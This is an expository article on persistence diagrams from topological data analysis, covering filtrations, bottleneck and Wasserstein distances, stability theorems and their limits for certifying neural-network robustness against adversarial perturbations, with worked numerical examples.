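# Persistence diagrams for studying and certifying neural network robustness

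## What persistence diagrams and robustness guarantees are

A persistence diagram is a set of points in the plane that summarises the shape of an object, such as a cloud of data points, a greyscale image, a weighted graph or the activity inside a neural network. Each point represents one feature of the shape, such as a cluster or a loop, and its coordinates give the scales at which the feature appears and disappears. Persistence diagrams are the main tool of topological data analysis, which applies topology (the study of properties that survive bending and stretching) to data.

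In machine learning, a classifier is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when its input changes a little. Neural networks often lack this property. Theorems about persistence diagrams show that a small change in the data moves the diagram only a small distance. A robust classifier seems to need a very similar guarantee, so researchers have tried to extend the bound from diagrams to predictions. How far it extends depends on what the diagram describes and how one measures a small change.

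### Components, loops and filtrations

Topology ignores lengths and angles and instead counts a shape's features. The most important here are connected components (separate pieces) and loops (closed paths around a hole). Homology counts features algebraically by assigning a series of vector spaces to the shape. The dimension of H0 is the number of components, the dimension of H1 is the number of loops, the dimension of H2 is the number of enclosed cavities, and so on. For example, a figure eight has one component and two loops, while a hollow sphere has one component, no loops and one cavity.

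A finite set of data points has no interesting topology by itself, since n points are just n separate components. Nearby points are therefore usually joined into a simplicial complex, which is a collection of simplices (points, edges, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional analogues). The collection must contain every face of each of its simplices, so if it contains a triangle, it also contains the triangle's three edges.

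On a complex, homology becomes linear algebra. Take the vector space whose basis is the p-dimensional simplices, with coefficients 0 and 1 and the rule 1 + 1 = 0. Let d_p send each simplex to the sum of its faces one dimension down. Then

$$H_p = \ker d_p \,/\, \operatorname{im} d_{p+1}.$$

The kernel contains the closed chains, and the quotient sets to zero those that bound a filled-in region. For example, the three edges of a triangle form a loop, but adding the triangle's interior makes that loop a boundary, so it no longer counts as a hole.

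We still have to decide how near counts as "nearby". Otter, Porter and colleagues (2017) point out in *A roadmap for the computation of persistent homology* that there is no clear choice in advance, and that persistent homology avoids the choice by using every scale at once. It works on a filtration, a family of shapes K_r in which K_r sits inside K_s whenever r ≤ s. Three ways of constructing a filtration cover most of the work on neural networks.

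The Vietoris–Rips filtration is the commonest. *RedZeD* (2026), a paper on algorithms for persistent homology, describes it as the method's usual application. At scale r it joins two points when their distance is at most r, then fills in every group of points whose members are all joined to one another:

$$\mathrm{Rips}_r(X) = \{\sigma \subseteq X : d(x,y) \le r \text{ for all } x,y \in \sigma\}.$$

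The Vietoris–Rips complex requires only pairwise distances, so it works just as well for genetic sequences as for points in space. With n points it can contain up to 2^n − 1 simplices, so in practice people stop at dimension two or three.

Papers define the scale differently. Here r is the distance itself, as in Botnan and Lesnick's *An Introduction to Multiparameter Persistence* (2022). Otter and colleagues also use this convention in their introduction, but their formal definition joins points at distance up to 2ε, which halves every number in the diagram. Anyone comparing bounds from two papers has to check first which convention each one uses.

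The alpha filtration needs less computation than Vietoris–Rips for points in Euclidean space. It grows a ball of radius r around each data point and trims the ball to the point's Voronoi cell, the region closer to that point than to any other data point. A set of points forms a simplex when their trimmed balls share a common point. The resulting complex always lies inside the Delaunay triangulation, a standard way of dividing the space between the points into simplices. It also has the same homology as the union of the untrimmed balls. For n points in the plane, it has only on the order of n simplices. *LandscapeSHAP* (2026), a paper on crediting predictions to topological features, contrasts this with the exponential worst case for Vietoris–Rips. In d dimensions the bound grows to roughly n to the power d/2, so the advantage shrinks as the dimension rises.

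The alpha and Vietoris–Rips filtrations can differ in their loops as well as their units. For three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1, balls growing around the points touch at radius 0.5 but leave a small gap in the middle until radius 0.577, so the alpha filtration has a short-lived loop. Vietoris–Rips fills the triangle as soon as its edges appear, so it has no loop.

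Sublevel-set filtrations start from a function f on a space and keep the part where f is at most t:

$$K_t = \{w : f(w) \le t\}.$$

Growing balls are the special case where f is the distance to the nearest data point. For a greyscale image, f is the pixel value. Otter and colleagues describe one way to build the shape, in which each pixel is a vertex, edges join neighbouring pixels, and squares fill the gaps between the edges. Each edge or square enters when the last of its pixels does. Suppose a 3-by-3 image has an outer ring of value 10 and a centre of value 200. The ring enters at 10 and forms a loop. All four squares include the centre pixel, so the loop isn't filled in until 200.

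### Birth, death and the diagram

As the scale grows, features appear and disappear. The inclusion of K_r in K_s induces a linear map from the homology of K_r to that of K_s, which identifies a loop at scale r with the same loop at scale s. A structure theorem shows that these homology spaces and maps decompose in essentially one way into intervals [b, d). Each interval represents a feature with birth b, death d and persistence d − b. The intervals form a barcode when drawn as horizontal bars and a persistence diagram when plotted as points (b, d), with one part of the diagram for H0, another for H1, and so on.

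Since death comes after birth, every point lies above the diagonal b = d, and points near it represent short-lived features. Chazal and Michel (2021), in *An Introduction to Topological Data Analysis*, give the common interpretation that features farther from the diagonal are more relevant. Otter and colleagues warn that the widespread practice of treating short-lived features as noise is not correct in general, and some applications rely on features with short or medium lifetimes.

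When two components merge, the younger one's bar ends and the older one's continues. For example, in a row of five pixels with values 2, 5, 1, 4, 3, components appear at 1, 2 and 3. At 4, the fourth pixel joins the components from 1 and 3, which gives the point (3, 4). At 5, the second pixel joins the two remaining components, which gives (2, 5). The component from 1 never ends, so its point is (1, ∞).

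The four corners of a unit square show both kinds of feature under Vietoris–Rips.

| Scale r | What enters | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | four corners | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | four sides | 1 | 1 |
| √2 ≈ 1.414 | two diagonals, four triangles, one tetrahedron | 1 | 0 |

Each corner starts as its own component. At r = 1 the four sides arrive together. Three of them suffice to connect the corners, so three H0 bars run from 0 to 1 and a single H0 bar runs on to infinity. The fourth side closes a loop. No triangle can fill it yet, because any triangle on these corners needs a diagonal, and the diagonals have length √2. When they arrive, all six pairs of corners are within range, every triangle comes in at once, and the loop closes up. So H1 has one point, (1, 1.414), with persistence 0.414. (All four corners appear at the same moment, so the rule about the younger component cannot pick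 out which one survives. The diagram comes out the same whichever one it is.)

Software finds these pairs by a form of Gaussian elimination. It lists the simplices in order of entry, each after its faces, and writes a square matrix of 0s and 1s in which column j marks the faces of simplex j. Then it adds earlier columns to later ones until no two columns have their lowest 1 in the same row. A lowest 1 in row i of column j means that simplex i created a feature and simplex j destroyed it. The square has fifteen simplices, which form seven pairs with one vertex left over. The leftover vertex gives the infinite bar, three pairs give the finite H0 bars, and one gives the loop. The other three pairs begin and end at √2, so they do not appear in the diagram. In the worst case, the running time grows with the cube of the number of simplices, which is one reason the size of a filtration matters.

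*A Brief History of Persistence* (Perea, 2018) traces the idea of persistence to Patrizio Frosini's size functions of 1992 and to Vanessa Robins's 1999 work on recovering the shape of attractors in dynamical systems from experimental data. *An axiomatic treatment of Persistent Homology* (2024) notes that size functions turned out to be the H0 case of persistent homology. In 2000, Herbert Edelsbrunner, David Letscher and Afra Zomorodian introduced the barcode and an efficient algorithm for a restricted class of three-dimensional complexes.

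### Measuring how far apart two diagrams are

Comparing diagrams means matching their points. Two diagrams rarely have the same number of points, so the definition adds every point of the diagonal to both of them, as many times as needed. A feature with no counterpart can then match the diagonal, as if it had shrunk to nothing. Write ‖x − y‖∞ for the larger of the difference in births and the difference in deaths. The bottleneck distance and the p-Wasserstein distance are

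$$d_B(D,D') = \inf_m \max_{(x,y)\in m} \|x-y\|_\infty,$$

$$W_p(D,D') = \inf_m \Big( \sum_{(x,y)\in m} \|x-y\|_\infty^{\,p} \Big)^{1/p},$$

where m ranges over all matchings. Sending a point (b, d) to the diagonal costs (d − b)/2, half its persistence. A point with infinite death can match only another such point. Under Vietoris–Rips that causes no trouble, since every finite dataset has exactly one, with birth 0.

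Suppose D has the points (1, 4) and (2, 2.6), and D′ has the single point (1.2, 4.1). The best matching pairs the two long-lived points, which are 0.2 apart, and sends (2, 2.6) to the diagonal, which is 0.3 away. The bottleneck distance is the larger of these two distances, 0.3. The 1-Wasserstein distance is their sum, 0.5. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.36.

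If D gains a hundred extra points with persistence 0.2, every one of them must move 0.1 to reach the diagonal. The bottleneck distance stays at 0.3, while the 1-Wasserstein distance rises to 10.5 and the 2-Wasserstein distance to about 1.06. Stability theorems bound how far a diagram moves by the size of the change in the data. They are easiest to prove for the bottleneck distance, and this example suggests why. Noise tends to produce many small features, and the bottleneck distance counts only the largest move needed to match the diagrams.

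The definition of Wasserstein distance also varies between papers. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between two matched points with the p-norm, while Chazal and Michel use the larger coordinate difference for every p. For the small pair above, before the extra points, the p-norm version gives 0.9 instead of 0.5 for p = 1 and 0.48 instead of 0.36 for p = 2. The versions agree at p = ∞, the bottleneck case. A guarantee "within Wasserstein distance 0.5" is therefore ambiguous unless the version is specified.

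### Adversarial examples and certificates

A classifier computes one score per class for an input x and answers with the class whose score is highest. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the classifier gets it wrong: a photograph of a cat, say, with changes too faint to notice, which the network labels as something else. To make "slightly" precise, one fixes a distance on inputs and a perturbation budget ε, and allows the attacker any altered input x′ within distance ε of x. In the definition that Agerberg and colleagues use, a classifier g is ε-robust at an input x with true label c if

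$$g(x') = c \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon.$$

The robustness radius at an input x is the largest ε for which the classifier gives the correct label to every input within distance ε of x. A classifier that gives all of these inputs the same wrong label is not robust at x.

A robustness guarantee depends on the distance used to measure changes to the input. For images, two common choices are the largest change to any one pixel and the Euclidean length of the whole change. An attacker who can change each pixel of a 10,000-pixel image by up to 0.01 can make a Euclidean change of up to 1, so a guarantee for Euclidean changes up to 0.1 would not cover most of the changes available to that attacker. For a classifier that takes persistence diagrams as inputs, the natural distances are the bottleneck and Wasserstein distances. A budget in either distance limits how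 far the diagram can move, which may correspond to a large or a small change in the underlying data.

Agerberg and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Katz and others that computing the robustness radius exactly is NP-complete, even for plain fully connected networks. So people bound the radius from above with attacks and from below with certificates. An attack is a search for an input x′ that changes the network's answer, usually by following the gradient of the network's error. If it succeeds at distance δ, the radius is less than δ. A certificate is a proof that no input within some distance ρ changes the answer, so the true radius is at least ρ, which is called a certified radius. For example, suppose a classifier on the number line answers "positive" above 0 and "negative" below. At the input 1, the true radius is 1. An attack that finds −0.2 shows only that the radius is less than 1.2,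 and a loose proof might certify a radius of only 0.4.

Many certificates rest on a Lipschitz constant. A map f has Lipschitz constant K if it never stretches a distance by more than a factor K:

$$d(f(x), f(x')) \le K \, d(x,x').$$

If f produces the scores and has Lipschitz constant K, a perturbation of size ε can move them by at most Kε, so the answer cannot change if the top score's lead is too large for that movement to erase. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound for the whole network, which is easy to prove but often very loose. Ten layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 2 give a combined bound of 1,024, though the network's actual maximum stretch may be far smaller. Agerberg and colleagues remark that the constant of a deep network is typically very large, and hard to compute or control during training. A very large K gives a very small certified radius,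 but this doesn't show that the network is fragile, because the bound may be loose.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget ε. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test inputs right, and an attack with budget ε breaks 30 of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 60 percent, because a better attack might break more. If a certificate covers 45 of the remaining 60 inputs, robust accuracy is also at least 45 percent, though a sharper proof might raise that bound. The other 15 inputs have been neither broken nor certified, so their robustness is unknown.

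This matters when papers compare methods. If a certificate guarantees classifier A 70 percent accuracy and an attack cuts classifier B to 30 percent at the same budget, in the same distance and on the same test inputs, then A is more robust, and no later work can change that. If instead A keeps 70 percent accuracy under an attack and B has a certificate for 30 percent, we can't tell which is more robust, because a stronger attack might lower A's figure and a better proof might raise B's. Claims that a method "improves robustness" because known attacks do worse against it are similarly inconclusive.

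### Diagrams of the data, the activations and the decision boundary

Researchers compute persistence diagrams of quite different things under the heading of neural networks, and three of them are easy to run together.

One kind of persistence diagram describes the input data and does not depend on the network. It is built from a point cloud using a Vietoris–Rips or alpha filtration, or from a single image using its pixel values.

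Another is the network's activations, the numbers its neurons output. The activations for a single input can supply weights for a graph of the neurons. With many inputs, each input's activations in a layer give a point, and the points form a cloud. *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (2022), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, uses such clouds and reports that a distance from persistent homology detects meaningful differences between layers.

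The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. It is a surface in input space, and its shape depends on the whole trained network. In *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) group decision boundaries with input and output spaces and put activations in a separate category, which had the most papers when they wrote. The rest of the survey covers network structure and training dynamics.

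A bound on one of these diagrams does not give a bound on the others. Turning an image of a 6 upside down keeps the same pixel values and neighbours, so the sublevel-set diagram is unchanged, but the right label becomes 9. In the failure that matters for security, the network's answer changes when the right label does not. If an attacker changes each pixel slightly, the theorems guarantee that the image's diagram also changes only slightly, but a network that reads the raw pixels can still change its answer because it does not use the diagram.

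If a layer stretches some distances by a factor of 50, a shift of 0.01 in the input can become a shift of 0.5 in the activations, and the persistence diagram of the activations can change accordingly. Bounding that change in terms of the input shift requires the layer's Lipschitz constant, which topology does not supply. The homology of the decision boundary also does not determine the robustness radius, which is the distance from a test input to the boundary. A straight line has the same homology whether it passes 10 units or 0.001 units from the input.

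The bound on changes in the diagram extends to a classifier's scores when the classifier computes them from the diagram alone. Three maps then lead from the data to the scores, with the diagram and a vector as the intermediate steps. If each map has a known Lipschitz constant, the product of the constants limits how much the scores can change for a given change in the data. If one map has no such constant, the guarantee covers only the steps before it.

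## Bounding how far a diagram moves when the data move

The step that turns data into a diagram is the best understood mathematically of the steps from data to a classifier's scores. Stability theorems bound a distance between two diagrams by a constant, often 1 or 2, times a distance between the objects they were computed from. The theorems use different distances, which are easy to confuse. For the same faint change to a small image, a bottleneck bound can be 0.031 and a 1-Wasserstein bound 221.

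### Functions on a fixed space

The original theorem concerns sublevel-set filtrations. Take two functions f and g on the same space, such as two greyscale images of the same size, and write ‖f − g‖∞ for the largest difference between them at any one place. Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved that

$$d_B(D(f), D(g)) \le \|f-g\|_\infty.$$

They assume that the space has the topology of a finite simplicial complex and that both functions are continuous and "tame". A function is tame if the homology of its sublevel sets changes at only finitely many thresholds and always has finite dimension. Botnan and Lesnick give a later version that drops continuity and keeps only a finiteness condition, so it covers images with sharp jumps between pixels.

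The reason is a pair of inclusions. Let ε = ‖f − g‖∞. Wherever f is at most t, g is at most t + ε, and the same holds with f and g exchanged, so

$$\{f \le t\} \subseteq \{g \le t+\varepsilon\} \subseteq \{f \le t+2\varepsilon\}.$$

Suppose f has a loop that survives from t to t + 2ε. Between those levels, the loop passes through a sublevel set of g. If it were trivial there, it would stay trivial afterwards, so g must have a loop too. Cohen-Steiner and colleagues use this argument to show that g has at least as many features born by b and still alive at c as f has features born by b − ε and still alive at c + ε. Most of their proof strengthens this comparison of counts to a one-to-one matching of points.

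*Persistent homology*, a set of lecture notes by Virk (2021), describes how two diagrams within bottleneck distance ε of each other can differ. Each point with persistence above 2ε in one diagram is matched to a point in the other whose birth and death each differ from its own by at most ε. Any number of points close to the diagonal, with persistence at most 2ε, can appear or vanish. In the earlier 3-by-3 image, which has a ring of value 10 around a centre of value 200, the loop is the point (10, 200). If noise changes each pixel by up to 8, the new diagram must still have a loop born between 2 and 18 that dies between 192 and 208.

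The theorem does not extend to where in the data features begin and end. For example, in a row of three pixels with values 1.00, 5 and 1.01, two components appear, one at each end, and merge at 5. The younger one started at the third pixel, so the diagram has the points (1.01, 5) and (1.00, ∞). If the first pixel is raised to 1.02, the points become (1.02, 5) and (1.01, ∞). Each has moved by 0.01, but the finite bar now starts at the first pixel instead of the third. Cohen-Steiner and colleagues point out this kind of switch in the 2005 paper and conclude that no stability result can hold for pairs of critical points. A small change in the data can therefore change which pixel or neuron a point in a diagram is traced back to.

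### Point clouds

The theorem for functions also covers point clouds in Euclidean space under the alpha filtration, because the filtration has the same persistence diagram as the function that gives the distance to the nearest data point. For two clouds X and Y, these distance functions differ by at most the Hausdorff distance d_H(X, Y), the smallest r such that every point of each cloud lies within r of some point of the other. The bottleneck distance between the two diagrams is therefore at most d_H(X, Y).

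Vietoris–Rips also works for data that do not sit in any common space. The natural way to compare two such datasets is to pair up their points and check how well the distances agree. A correspondence C between X and Y is a set of pairs (x, y) in which every point of X and every point of Y occurs at least once. One point may have several partners, so the datasets can differ in size. The distortion of C, written dis(C), is the worst disagreement: take any two pairs in C, compare the distance between their points in X with the distance between their points in Y, and record the largest difference that occurs. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is half the smallest distortion that any correspondence achieves:

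$$d_{GH}(X,Y) = \tfrac12 \inf_C \operatorname{dis}(C).$$

The Gromov-Hausdorff distance also equals the smallest Hausdorff distance achievable by placing both datasets in a common space while preserving the distances within each. It is therefore never larger than the ordinary Hausdorff distance, and rotating or shifting either dataset does not change it.

Frédéric Chazal and others proved the stability bound for finite datasets in 2009. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2013), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, extended it to infinite ones that a finite sample can approximate at every resolution, and gave a simpler proof:

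$$d_B(D(\mathrm{Rips}(X)), D(\mathrm{Rips}(Y))) \le 2\,d_{GH}(X,Y).$$

The proof starts with a correspondence C of distortion at most ε. Take a simplex σ of Rips_r(X), so that all its vertices lie within r of one another. If y and y′ are partners of the vertices x and x′, then

$$d_Y(y,y') \le d_X(x,x') + \varepsilon \le r + \varepsilon.$$

So any partners of the vertices of σ span a simplex of Rips_{r+ε}(Y). Choosing one partner φ(x) for each x therefore gives a map φ that carries Rips_r(X), with its components and loops, into Rips_{r+ε}(Y) at every scale r. The choice of partners does not change the map on homology, because any two choices send σ to simplices that lie inside a common simplex, and one image can slide across it to the other. Likewise, choosing a partner ψ(y) for each y gives maps from Rips_r(Y) to Rips_{r+ε}(X).

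A round trip from X to Y and back takes x to ψ(φ(x)), which may differ from x, but both points are partners of φ(x). The sliding argument applies again, so the round trip has the same effect on homology as leaving every point fixed and raising the scale by 2ε. The same is true of a round trip from Y.

When two filtrations have maps of this kind between their homology spaces, their homologies are ε-interleaved. The inclusions between sublevel sets of f and g also give an interleaving. The isometry theorem, which Virk states in the lecture notes, connects interleavings to matchings of points. It says that the smallest ε for which an interleaving exists equals the bottleneck distance between the diagrams. A single bar [b, d) compared with an empty diagram illustrates this. The interleaving maps send the bar to the zero space and back, and their composite is the map that raises the scale by 2ε.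 That map must therefore be zero from any starting point in the bar, which requires 2ε ≥ d − b, or ε ≥ (d − b)/2. This lower bound is the distance from the point (b, d) to the diagonal. Applying the theorem to the best correspondence then gives the bound of 2d_GH.

Chazal and colleagues note that their argument never uses the triangle inequality. The bound therefore holds for any symmetric dissimilarity in which no point is farther from itself than from any other point. For example, it holds for one minus the correlation between two neurons' activity, which is not a true distance.

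### The factor of 2

Some texts give the Vietoris–Rips bound as d_GH instead of 2d_GH, usually because they measure scale as half the distance between points, which halves the bottleneck distance.

Balitskiy, Coskunuzer and Mémoli (2024), in *Geometric Bounds for Persistence*, explain the relation between the two scales geometrically. Any compact dataset can be placed in a space of functions under the sup-norm without changing its distances. There, the union of balls of radius s around the data has the same topology up to continuous deformation as the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale 2s. Moving the data by δ shifts the radii by at most δ and the Vietoris–Rips scale by at most 2δ.

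When scale equals distance, the factor of 2 in the bound cannot be reduced in general. An example is two points at distance 1 compared with two points at distance 1.2. Their diagrams have one finite bar each, (0, 1) and (0, 1.2), and are 0.2 apart, which is twice the Gromov–Hausdorff distance of 0.1. Botnan and Lesnick define scale as the full distance but print the bound without the 2, so their version is false for this example.

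### Two changes to the unit square

The Vietoris–Rips diagram of the unit square's corners has three finite H0 points at (0, 1) and one H1 point at (1, 1.414). Moving one corner outward along its diagonal by 0.1 lengthens the two sides that meet there to √(0.0707² + 1.0707²) ≈ 1.073. The loop needs both sides to close, so its birth rises to the same value. Its death stays at 1.414, because the diagonal between the two neighbouring corners is unchanged and is enough to fill the loop with two triangles. In H0, one of the three finite bars lengthens from 1 to 1.073.

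Pairing each corner with its own new position gives a distortion of 0.1, because the longer diagonal grows by 0.1 and no other distance changes by more. No correspondence has a smaller distortion, because the diameters of the two sets differ by 0.1. The bound is 0.1, while the diagram actually moves by 0.073.

With the corner restored and a fifth point added at the centre, 0.707 from each corner, all four corners connect to the centre at scale 0.707. Each side appears at scale 1 and immediately forms a triangle with the centre, so no loop ever appears. The old H1 point is therefore matched to the diagonal, at a distance of 0.207. H0 now has four finite points at (0, 0.707) instead of three at (0, 1). Three of them can be matched to the old ones at a distance of 0.293 each, and the fourth to the diagonal at a distance of 0.354.

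| Change | New H1 point | Move in H0 | Move in H1 | 2 × Gromov–Hausdorff | 2 × Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One corner out by 0.1 | (1.073, 1.414) | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| New point at the centre | none | 0.354 | 0.207 | 0.707 | 1.414 |

The last column is the bound people usually compute, because Hausdorff distances are easy to calculate and Gromov–Hausdorff distances are not. For the added point, this bound is four times the distance the diagram actually moves. The tighter bound is 0.707 because, when five points are matched to four, two of the five must be matched to the same point, and no two of the five are closer than 0.707.

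The bound can guarantee that the loop survives small movements, because removing it requires moving the diagram by at least 0.207. If every corner moves by less than 0.103, no distance changes by more than 0.206, so the loop remains. Adding one point in the wrong place removes the loop, which is consistent with the theorem because the new point is far from all the others. Botnan and Lesnick show the same effect on a larger scale, where adding a few points to a ring of data removes its long H1 bar. They call the Vietoris–Rips and growing-ball constructions "highly unstable to outliers", and researchers have designed other filtrations to resist such points.

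### Adding up all the moves

A bound on the bottleneck distance does not limit how many points move. A Wasserstein bound does, and it is stronger for smaller p because W_p never increases as p grows. Several popular methods for turning diagrams into vectors have guarantees stated in terms of W₁, so a bottleneck bound is not enough to apply them.

Skraba and Turner (2020), in *Wasserstein Stability for Persistence Diagrams*, proved such a bound for functions on a finite complex K. A function f gives every cell (a vertex, edge, triangle, square and so on) the value at which it enters, and no cell enters before its faces. The distance between two such functions is a sum over the cells,

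$$\|f-g\|_p = \Big(\sum_{\sigma\in K} |f(\sigma)-g(\sigma)|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

and the theorem is

$$W_p(D(f),D(g)) \le \|f-g\|_p.$$

The bound is for the Wasserstein distance that measures the gap between matched points with the p-norm. The p-norm is never smaller than the larger of the two coordinate differences, so the bound also holds for the version of the distance that uses that larger difference.

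Their proof moves f to g in a straight line and follows the diagram along the way.

1. Each cell either creates a feature or destroys one. A point of the diagram therefore corresponds to a pair of cells (σ, τ), with birth f(σ) and death f(τ), and no cell belongs to more than one pair.
2. Suppose first that f and g put the cells in the same order. Then the pairs are the same for both, and the point (f(σ), f(τ)) moves to (g(σ), g(τ)). The p-th power of this move is |f(σ) − g(σ)|^p + |f(τ) − g(τ)|^p. Adding up over all pairs uses each cell at most once, so the total is at most the p-th power of ‖f − g‖_p.
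3. In general, let f_t = (1 − t)f + tg for t between 0 and 1. Every f_t still puts faces before the cells they belong to. The value of each cell changes linearly with t, so two cells can swap order at most once. There are finitely many cells and hence finitely many swaps, at times a₁ < a₂ < … < a_n.
4. Between consecutive swaps the order is constant and step 2 applies. Set a₀ = 0 and a_{n+1} = 1. The stretch from a_i to a_{i+1} then moves the diagram by at most (a_{i+1} − a_i)‖f − g‖_p. These fractions add up to 1, so by the triangle inequality the whole journey costs at most ‖f − g‖_p.

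The pairs may change at a swap, but the diagram does not jump, because the two cells have the same value at that moment. In the row of three pixels, the first pixel rises from 1.00 to 1.02 and equals the third pixel halfway, at 1.01. Until then, only the birth of the infinite bar moves, from 1.00 to 1.01. Afterwards, only the birth of the finite bar moves, from 1.01 to 1.02. The 1-Wasserstein distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, which equals the change in the first pixel, so the bound is sharp here.

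With p = ∞, the same four steps prove the sup-norm theorem for finite complexes using little more than sorting.

### The bounds for a small image

To apply the cellular theorem to an image, we need to know how many cells one pixel can affect. If pixels are vertices, then each one belongs to at most four edges and four squares, which makes nine cells with the vertex itself. In d dimensions the number is 3^d. Skraba and Turner therefore give the bound

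$$W_p(D(f),D(g)) \le 3^d\,\|f-g\|_p,$$

where the norm now sums over pixels only. (Their argument in fact yields the smaller constant 3^{d/p}, which for a flat image is 9 when p = 1 and 3 when p = 2.)

If every pixel in a 28-by-28 image with values between 0 and 1 changes by 8/255, or about 0.031, the bottleneck bound is 0.031, whatever the size of the image. For p = 1, the changes to the 784 pixels add up to 24.6, and the bound is 9 times that, or 221. For p = 2, the norm of the change is 0.88 and the bound is 7.9, or 2.6 with the smaller constant.

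A bound of 221 is close to useless. A full-contrast checkerboard of black and white pixels is only 195.5 away from a blank black image in 1-Wasserstein distance, if we measure each move by the larger coordinate difference. Part of the excess comes from the constant 9, which ignores the edge of the image and counts a shared cell once for each of its pixels. Counting the cells directly lowers the bound to 95, since there are 55² = 3,025 cells and each changes by at most 0.031. In the other common construction, where pixels are squares instead of vertices, there are 57² cells and the bound is 102.

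The true 1-Wasserstein distance can still be large. For example, we can darken alternate pixels of a uniform grey image by 8/255 and lighten the rest by the same amount, as on a chessboard. The change is too faint to notice, but the 392 dark pixels now appear as separate components, which all merge when the light pixels are added. This gives 391 new finite points with persistence 0.063. The bottleneck distance is 0.031, equal to its bound, but the 1-Wasserstein distance is 12.3 because it adds up the contributions of all the points.

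The W₁ bound also grows with resolution. On a 56-by-56 image, the same change to every pixel makes the sum four times as large, and the bound with constant 9 rises to about 885.

### Wasserstein bounds for point clouds

A Vietoris–Rips filtration on n points is a function on a complex with 2^n − 1 simplices, so the cellular theorem applies to it. Moving one point can change the value of almost half of these simplices, however, and the bound is hopeless if all of them count. Skraba and Turner observe that only simplices that create or destroy a feature matter. Let C be the largest number of such simplices, for k-dimensional features, whose entry times depend on edges at any one data point. If C is finite for all clouds in d-dimensional space, then

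$$W_p(D_k(X),D_k(Y)) \le C^{1/p}\,\inf_{\text{corr.}}\Big(\sum_{(x,y)} \|x-y\|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where D_k is the part of the diagram for k-dimensional features and the infimum runs over correspondences. It is a version of the Hausdorff distance that adds up the moves instead of taking the largest.

Whether C is finite depends on geometry, but for H0 it always is. If two edges leave the same point at an angle of 60 degrees or less, their far ends are no farther apart than the length of the longer edge. A path therefore already connects the longer edge's two ends when that edge is added, so it cannot merge two components. The edges that do merge components must be spread out around the point, which limits their number to at most six in the plane. A longer argument of the same kind gives a limit of 18 for loops in the plane.

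In three or more dimensions, the limit fails for loops. Skraba and Turner take many thin rectangles whose long sides are slightly shorter than r and whose diagonals are slightly longer than r, and arrange them around a great circle of a sphere of radius r. Each rectangle carries a short-lived loop. They put one more point at the centre of the sphere. At scale r, this point connects to every corner and fills all the loops, so moving it changes all their death times. With n rectangles, one small move shifts n points of the diagram, so no constant works for every n. In d-dimensional space with d at least 3, similar constructions rule out a constant for features of every dimension from 1 to d − 1. Skraba and Turner conjecture that the constant is finite for features of dimension d and above, but this would help little with data in hundreds of dimensions when people compute only H0 and H1.

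Limiting the number of points gives a finite constant, but the constant grows quickly with that limit. For loops in clouds of fewer than ten points, Skraba and Turner's formula gives 4,950. Cao and Monod (2022), in *Approximating Persistent Homology for Large Datasets*, use the theorem in this form and remark that no Wasserstein result existed at the time for general finite metric spaces. For H1 diagrams of high-dimensional data, the bottleneck bound is therefore usually the only one with a reasonable constant.

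### The Lipschitz theorem and its misuse

Papers on applications often cite an older Wasserstein result instead. Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2010), in *Lipschitz Functions Have Lp-stable Persistence*, consider two tame Lipschitz functions on a compact space X and prove that

$$W_p(D(f),D(g)) \le C^{1/p}\,\|f-g\|_\infty^{\,1-k/p} \quad \text{for } p \ge k.$$

The number k depends on the space X. It must be large enough that, for every function on X with Lipschitz constant at most 1, the sum of the k-th powers of all persistences stays below one fixed limit. C is that limit times the k-th power of the larger of the two functions' Lipschitz constants.

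The proof starts from a matching that moves no point farther than ε = ‖f − g‖∞, which exists by the sup-norm theorem. The sum of the p-th powers of the distances moved is at most ε^{p−k} times the sum of their k-th powers. No pair of points has to move farther than the average of their two persistences, so the sum of k-th powers is at most C. Taking the p-th root gives the result.

Skraba and Turner show that k must be at least d on a d-dimensional space. They fill the space with disjoint balls of radius r and use a function that rises with slope 1 from the edge of each ball to a peak of height r at its centre. Each peak adds one point of persistence r to the diagram, and the number of peaks grows like 1/r^d. The sum of the k-th powers of the persistences therefore scales like r^{k−d}, which is unbounded as r shrinks unless k ≥ d.

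For example, a unit square has room for 2,500 tents with r = 0.01, or 250,000 with r = 0.001. Here are the distances between their diagrams and the diagram of the zero function.

| Height r (= sup-norm) | Bottleneck | W₄ | W₂ | W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.011 | 0.25 | 125 |

When the tents shrink by a factor of 10, so does the bottleneck distance. W₄ shrinks only by a factor of √10, which agrees with the exponent 1 − 2/4. W₂ does not change, because at p = k the exponent is zero and the theorem gives only a constant. W₁ grows tenfold even though the two functions have become more alike. This is consistent with the cellular theorem, because a grid fine enough to hold the smaller tents has many more cells to sum over.

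Skraba and Turner complain that the Lipschitz theorem "appears to be one of the most misunderstood and miscited results" in topological data analysis. They list three common errors. Authors use p = 1 or 2 for high-dimensional data, where the theorem requires p to be at least the dimension. They claim that the diagram depends on the data in a Lipschitz way, although the exponent is less than 1 for every finite p. And they apply the theorem to Vietoris–Rips filtrations, which it does not cover. Many of these claims now follow from the cellular theorem, though with different constants and a different distance on the data. (Skraba and Turner's own restatement of the old theorem has the exponent upside down, as 1 − p/k, so it is safer to quote the 2010 paper.)

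### Different data with the same diagram

All these theorems give upper bounds on the distance between diagrams, so they also give lower bounds on the distance between datasets. For example, if two Vietoris–Rips diagrams are 0.4 apart, the datasets are at least 0.2 apart in Gromov–Hausdorff distance. Balitskiy and colleagues mention that lower bounds of this kind for the distance between spheres are smaller than the true distances.

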